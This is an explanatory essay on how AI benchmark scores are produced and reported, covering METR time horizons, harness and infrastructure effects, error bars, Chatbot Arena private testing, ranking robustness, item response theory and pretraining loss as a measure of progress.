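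METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of nearly two hours. These times describe how long a person would need to do the task, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

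Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

METR had last logged an update in May, so the data leave out the strongest models of late 2026.

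The gap between the two columns matters when deciding what to delegate. Claude Opus 4.6 has even odds of completing a task that takes a person a day and a half of work, but its odds rise to four in five only when the task would take a person about an hour.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also wider than compounding errors alone would produce. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would be nearly four hours. The actual ratios in the table range from about 10% to 19%, so something besides length evidently makes tasks hard for these models. Some fairly short tasks probably include something a model cannot do, and some long ones consist mostly of work it does well.

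The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, so they double in less than four months instead of nearly eight. A comment on the post points out that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together but have begun to diverge. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.4. With intervals as wide as those in the table, this difference could easily be due to chance.

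The intervals are wide partly because METR is running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set, but acknowledges that the latest models fail few of the new tasks too. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends on a handful of long tasks and on the shape of the curve. It also depends on the kinds of task METR includes, which are mainly from software and research. Work that counts as a success may still be work that a colleague would reject, as METR's study with maintainers found.

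### Long projects with and without people

Some research projects take people months, far beyond these horizons. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents performed on one such project in Epoch AI's InnovationEval evaluation. The agents had to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique in the unseen paper has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

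This is an early result based on comparison with a single paper, and the standard is high. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so the agents were competing with a success chosen in hindsight. Most human researchers starting from the same point would probably have fallen short too. Still, the agents did much worse than one might expect of models that can solve most of the tasks on a coding benchmark.

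AI companies' own work gives a different view because people there can step in whenever an agent goes wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

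That figure is not a failure rate, because a programmer may step in when the AI has made a mistake or when nobody has told it what the new feature should do. But it shows how far a company with some of the best models in the world is from leaving most changes entirely to them.

Steering can be a very efficient use of people's time. For example, a model that gets 99% of steps right and has to complete 100 will need about 273 steps on average if a person checks only the finished work and has the model start again after any mistake. If the person checks after every 25 steps and sends back only the faulty part, the model will need about 129. The person makes about five checks instead of three, but each covers a quarter as much work. An agent that works well under this arrangement could still be unfit to work alone, so Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs should depend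 on how much autonomy it has.

In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people could still be steering most changes. His claim is harder to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration, unless the help became much more valuable within a few weeks or he was counting gains that the report's measure of overall progress missed.

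## How do reporting choices change what a score seems to say?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its results table listed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The same row listed 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is a much better model, but the two were tested under different conditions. Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, as OpenAI disclosed in a footnote, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the benchmark's standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely without this caveat, including in TNW's own coverage.

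### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI had explained the effect of the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

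ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The table shows the results ARC Prize published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Provider Adapter" is a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
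| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The improvement in the standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Both harnesses are sensible choices for their purposes. ARC Prize wants to compare models through one simple interface, while OpenAI wants to know how its model performs with the settings its products use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with separate labels.

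OpenAI's table also listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report that the same model scored 99.95% in their harness. They were testing their own product, but the result suggests that much of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 came from the harnesses.

On coding benchmarks the differences are usually smaller, though often large enough to change a ranking. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well models understand a codebase, gives GPT-5.4 a score of 40.8 in OpenAI's Codex and 36.3 in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports two scores for Claude Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 84.3% from OpenAI and 88.0% from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 scored 88.0%, which is 3.7 points ahead of Mythos 5 by OpenAI's figure and level with it by Anthropic's.

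### What happens under equal conditions

The obvious remedy is for one team to test every model in the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models this way on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness.

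The team's software recorded the cost and full log of every run. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a user could match or beat the accuracy of the most expensive model tested for less money. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Readers can't see these differences in cost if a table shows only accuracy.

Using the same harness for every model could still unintentionally favour one company. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark also usually beat a general-purpose one, as they did in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

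The abstract describes the paper's best-known finding as higher reasoning effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the results section reports only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra effort made no difference, chance would produce about 18 falls, plus some ties. The data therefore show no reliable benefit from extra reasoning, but they don't show that it did harm. The high setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, which is very small by current standards. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort.

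### Effort, attempts and memory

OpenAI's launch table reports each model's highest score at any effort level, so it lists Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, from the "high" setting, rather than the 98.6% it got at "max". Reporting the best of several settings slightly inflates a score because it favours lucky results. Buyers also need to know which setting produced the score, since the product may run at a cheaper one.

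The number of attempts can matter more. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra leads by just over 30 points on either measure, but comparing its four-attempt score with GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt score would increase the lead to 43 points. The gain from extra attempts is also hard to predict from the single-attempt score. If GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four, so it evidently failed many of the same tasks each time.

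Even the computer that runs the test affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power, using the same harness throughout. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

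Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Technical failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while technical failures fell by only 1.6 points. With the additional resources, the model could use methods that had previously been impossible.

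One task involves fitting a statistical model to data. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore determines which approach succeeds. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

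Internet access is another setting, and it can affect a score far more. When Cursor sealed each project's change history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Testers can also leave tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models, because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

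A small change in the grader can also move a score by several points. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". On its index, Llama 4 Scout then rose from 36 to 43, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick from 49 to 50.

### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the same week around the start of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collected their scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE: 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A reader comparing these scores would conclude that Meta had the best coding model.

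The top three scores span only 1.7 points, or about two of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The benchmark's leaderboard shows a margin of error beside each score. A June copy of the leaderboard in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) shows margins of 4 and 6 points for the two leading models.

The companies had not run a common experiment either. Each tested its own model and copied many of the other scores from rivals' announcements or public leaderboards. Marie doesn't object to copying a score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But a company can spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model and then compare the result with a competitor's older score, obtained with less careful tuning.

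Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it scores 75.4% in Anthropic's table, 68.3% in Meta's and 70.2% in OpenAI's. OpenAI used an offline subset of the tasks, and noted that Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading. Readers can't tell which version a company ran from the benchmark's name alone.

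The choice of tests and models in a table also affects how strong a score looks. Astra leads the DeepSWE row in OpenAI's table, but the table omits Muse Spark 1.3, which scored higher. To its credit, OpenAI does include coding tests on which Astra loses. Astra comes first in three of the six coding rows, yet OpenAI calls it "the best model for software engineering to date" in the text above them.

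### When a one-point lead means nothing

An error bar is a range around a score that shows how far luck might have moved it. This luck comes partly from which tasks the benchmark includes and partly from how the model's performance varies between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores and compare models question by question, not only by total score.

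A paired comparison tests two models on the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks largely cancels out. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better.

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 395, a lead of one percentage point. If A solved 30 tasks that B failed and B solved 25 that A failed, the comparison is like getting 30 heads in 55 coin tosses. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 59% of the time. The evidence for A is strongest if it solved five tasks that B failed and B solved none that A failed, but even that split would happen by chance about 6% of the time. A one-point lead from a single run of each model on 500 tasks therefore never meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

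Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of chance on a score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the sampling temperature set to zero. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A tester would then need about 18 runs of each model before a one-point lead was twice its standard error.

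On HumanEval's 164 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that pairing the results and averaging over repeated runs reduces the error in a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

Repeated runs of the same task should not be counted as separate tasks. Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks ten times each and always solves the same 25. Counting these as 500 separate results gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct standard error for estimating how the model would do on other tasks of this kind is 7.1 points, because it has attempted only 50 tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another finding that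 typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

None of these calculations accounts for differences in harness, memory or grading. A company could run its model a hundred times and publish a small error bar, yet lead only because its rival's model ran on a machine with less memory.

### Private tests in Chatbot Arena

Developers can also test several models and publish only the best result. The most thoroughly documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors to this website type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

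1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the results. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company that also has models on the site.

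To see what a company might gain by hiding the lower of two scores, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 the first time and 1069 the second, and four other models scored in between. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena's operators replied that the first pair of scores had overlapping error bars, which is true. They also disputed the paper's simulation, in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. That result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and elsewhere the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points from 20 versions. The operators estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in.

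The operators are probably right about luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. New votes after release would gradually correct this, but they would not correct for a company choosing the version whose style visitors like best, because new visitors would like it too. The operators see that choice as the site helping companies find their best models, but it is also a way to fit a model to the tastes of one website's visitors.

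The score a company advertises can differ widely from that of the model it releases. According to Willison, when Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it second on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emojis, and it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

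The operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically prohibited customised models, and Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

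The site has since tightened its rules. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published that May, treated its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in September the operators extended a similar label to every model with anonymous test votes. Under the policy that Arena (2026) adopted in April, developers whose models get a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model, and the site removes the score if they don't.

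These changes would probably have prevented the Llama 4 confusion. But Singh and colleagues mainly recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The current policy still lets companies test multiple versions and receive the results privately, so a reader who sees a high score cannot tell whether it belongs to a company's only entry or the best of thirty versions.

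### From a score to a slogan

A company can report a score accurately and still give readers the wrong idea. Qwen3-Coder's developers called its coding "exceptional" based on results mostly on issue fixing. In a blog post that Shibaev and colleagues quote, another company then declared that Chinese models were "winning" and compared Qwen3-Coder's 67% on SWE-bench with GPT-4.1's 54.6%.

A lead of 12.4 points on several hundred tasks is far too large to be luck, so better error bars would not have helped here. The comparison became misleading because its subject changed twice, from fixing issues to coding, and then from one model to a whole country's AI industry. The blog post's comparison involved only one American model. Shibaev and colleagues consider each step understandable, since developers have limited space and want a readable summary. The GPT-5 model card, for instance, reported only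 two coding benchmarks. But a manager who reads only the last version may choose a model for work that none of the tests covered.

Readers also need to know whether a model had seen the test questions during training. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers who publish results on a public test also publish either their training data or statistics on how much of the test it contains. Of the 30 models they examined, nine met this standard, four by releasing the data and five by publishing statistics. The researchers obtained new information about three more models by contacting developers, so some developers could evidently have disclosed more.

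## How well do benchmark gains track real progress?

Most of the faults described so far change the size of a score. A benchmark with these faults can still rank two models correctly, which may be all a researcher needs to choose a method to build on. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on both the Ladder and the proposal to prepare every model equally, thinks machine learning advanced this way for decades.

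In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the ranking of models on one dataset largely carries over to others, although a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one. He accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that competition encourages gaming. Researchers also ignored the textbook advice to lock test data away and put it online, where popular benchmarks drew millions of downloads. In theory this should have ruined the benchmarks, yet models that did better on ImageNet also did better elsewhere. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", which Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) also quotes.

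### Rankings on new data

Some of the best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which reports that models did 11 to 14% worse on a rebuilt ImageNet test but kept their order. Recht and colleagues also made a version with clearer photographs, which most human annotators had matched to the intended label. When models could make five guesses per photograph, the 13 that had led the original test lost only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points on this version, and none moved by more than one place. The size of the drop therefore depended heavily on the choice of photographs and scoring rule, but the ranking barely changed.

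In a more demanding experiment, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet's size and number of categories but was otherwise as different as they could make it. People had carefully curated ImageNet, whereas a program chose ImageNot's pictures from the web using only their captions. The researchers then trained well-known image-recognition methods on ImageNot from scratch. According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the methods ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each method's relative improvement over earlier ones also carried over.

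Freiesleben and Zezulka count six methods in this comparison. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is very unlikely to be luck. But these methods came from years of major advances, and the experiment provides little evidence about two models that are half a point apart. It also tested whether a better method stays better after retraining, which matters more to researchers than to someone buying a finished model.

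Rankings can survive because many errors affect every model in roughly the same way. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions and a share e of the stored answers is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a will then have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 82% and 74%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model still scores higher. Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per item, because labelling a new item helps more than relabelling an old one.

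This reasoning fails if the errors favour particular models. For example, a SWE-bench task that requires an unstated parameter name favours a model that has memorised the original fix. ImageNet had some protection against unequal preparation because competitors generally trained on the same images, so a higher score usually came from a better method.

### Why language models are a harder case

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what those contain. Hardt compares benchmarking these models to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings from different benchmarks agree much better when every model gets the same training before the test, but outsiders can rarely give the leading closed models that training.

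Language models can also attempt almost any task, so developers often combine results from many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models. No voting system is perfect, and a ranking based on more varied tasks is more sensitive to changes that should not matter. The table gives an invented example in which models A and B are ranked on three tasks. Two weak models, C and D, are then added, and they beat A only on the third task.

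| Models in the comparison | Model | Task 1 rank | Task 2 rank | Task 3 rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A and B | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, B, C and D | A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| A, B, C and D | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B takes first place from A although neither model has changed. Averaging percentage scores instead of ranks avoids this reversal, but it gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

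Hardt's most serious worry is that models will become better than the people who grade them. AI judges can grade far more answers than people can, but they are biased in their own favour. Researchers can correct for this with a small number of human verdicts. However, if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts. If researchers have 200 human verdicts, an unlimited supply of AI verdicts would be at most as useful as 200 more human ones. Computer-checked proofs avoid this problem, but it still applies to judging whether code is good enough to merge.

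### What many benchmarks have in common

Another argument for benchmarks is that models that do well on one tend to do well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The correlations between tasks were all positive and averaged 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks about recalling details from lists, but only 0.11 between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars.

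This pattern suggests that the tasks partly measure something in common. Psychologists have long dealt with the same pattern in human test scores, and one of their tools is item response theory. It estimates a "latent" ability, which nobody can observe directly, from answers to many questions. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where θ is the ability of the person or model, β is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and α is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. On a multiple-choice question with four options and α = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success. A model two units better has a 91% chance.

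A computer searches for the model abilities and question properties that best explain all the results together. If strong and weak models pass a question equally often, its α will be close to zero and the question will have little effect on the estimates. A combined measure can therefore tolerate some bad questions, as long as they don't all favour the same models.

Kearns adapted this curve to whole tasks and found that much of the common factor came from model size, since larger models were generally better at everything. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of similar size, those that did better on one task therefore still tended to do better on others.

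Earlier methods ignored either model size or measurement error. Kearns proposed a statistical method with five abilities, in which an AI model's size affects its abilities and its abilities affect its scores, with some error. To test it, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models on the hidden task to estimate how those abilities related to it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. These predictions were more accurate than those of an earlier method that compressed the scores without allowing for error. This test is useful because forecasters also have to predict the performance of stronger models from that of weaker ones. When describing existing scores, the new method did better on two measures that penalise complexity but slightly worse on several others.

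Users still can't tell from a general ability estimate whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from the demands of each question. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, most covering abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, rating each demand from 0 to 5 or more.

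One example is a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. To predict that Sally will look where she left it, a model has to understand that she has a false belief. The question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two other scales measure how much work a question combines and how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common one.

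Zhou and colleagues rated the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales as the demands of the questions. If a question demands level 4 of an ability and a model has only level 2, the model will probably fail, even if its other abilities are sufficient. A program that used these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. Judging by the ratings, many benchmarks also seem to measure something different from what their designers intended.

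These results are good evidence that benchmark scores contain information about more than the benchmark itself, but they don't show that scores track useful ability in general. If every developer trains for programming and mathematics, the best-funded will tend to have the highest scores in both. A common factor would then appear even if their models had improved at little else. Predicting scores on a hidden benchmark doesn't rule this out, because the hidden benchmark usually resembles the others.

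Trends in combined scores raise the same difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The group later examined four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, fields that developers have targeted and in which computers can easily check answers.

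The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. Epoch AI suggests this difference as one explanation, but warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived.

The timing at different companies also points to training methods. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist notes that scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR thinks AI assistance probably drove much of Anthropic's later acceleration but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Under either explanation, the models could have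 become much better at the tested kinds of work, so the gains may be real but narrower than the word "capabilities" suggests.

### Predicting text instead of passing tests

Pretraining loss offers a different check. It measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to answer questions or use tools. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". Over a text of N tokens, the loss is

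L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to this number, which here is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Developers optimise text-prediction loss very hard, since pretraining mostly consists of reducing it. But when the test text is private and absent from the training data, there are few ways to lower the loss other than predicting better. There is no weak test suite to exploit, and harnesses and retries don't affect the result.

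Loss also has a fairly regular relationship with benchmark scores. Du and colleagues (2024) found that it predicted performance on 12 varied datasets regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. When the ratio of training data to model size was fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law. Such regularity would be surprising if benchmark scores were mostly noise.

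In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its main models on its private code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data on 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

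The exact multiple is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer and so harder to predict, failing to correct for this would hide some earlier progress and exaggerate the recent acceleration.

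The acceleration may also be temporary. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, around March 2026. In that case, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

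Benchmark scores and loss have not moved together. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure these later gains.

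In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching change in the trend of the Epoch index or its own index. METR offers one possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem, and that this skill can improve without much change in loss.

The flat years are weak evidence that benchmark gains were false, because a model that learns to work through a problem step by step can solve more problems without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. The fall in loss on private code since early 2026 is better evidence of progress, because training aimed at particular benchmarks would not easily produce it.

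Some of this advantage could disappear if developers agree to keep loss above a certain level, as Pachocki proposes. Companies would then have a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

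### Why profits have lagged behind scores

Company profits are much harder to raise by training for a test than benchmark scores are. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit. This share had not grown, although scores on difficult coding benchmarks had risen greatly over roughly the same period.

Inflated scores could explain some of the difference. If a model passes tests by remembering fixes or writing code that a maintainer would reject, a company will gain less from it than the score suggests. But inflation probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because models have also improved on work that is harder to fake. They have produced new mathematical proofs, and the best agents now complete several times as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as the best agents did when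 the index was released. They still fail on most of those projects, so one would not expect a large effect on profits yet.

Companies can also be slow to use what models can already do. Willison (2024) quoted an essay arguing that the development of AI applications lagged far behind the models' capabilities, particularly because of unreliability. The essay gave the hypothetical example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. A company might need months to build checks around an unreliable model, and by then the model's developers may have released a better one.

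Benchmarks also leave out much of a job. Suppose a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI halves that time. The whole job then takes only a sixth less time, and the saving shrinks further if colleagues have to spend longer reviewing the code. Chen and Stratton found such extra review in firms that adopted coding agents. So even a benchmark that accurately measures how well models write code could be a poor guide to how much a firm will save.

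The survey also counts a company the same way whether AI raised its profit by 0.1% or 10%, so the share of companies reporting a gain can stay flat while the gains grow. Competition may also lead companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, which would help the economy without raising profits. Slow adoption and the work that benchmarks leave out therefore seem more important than inflated scores, but the survey cannot separate the effects of the three.

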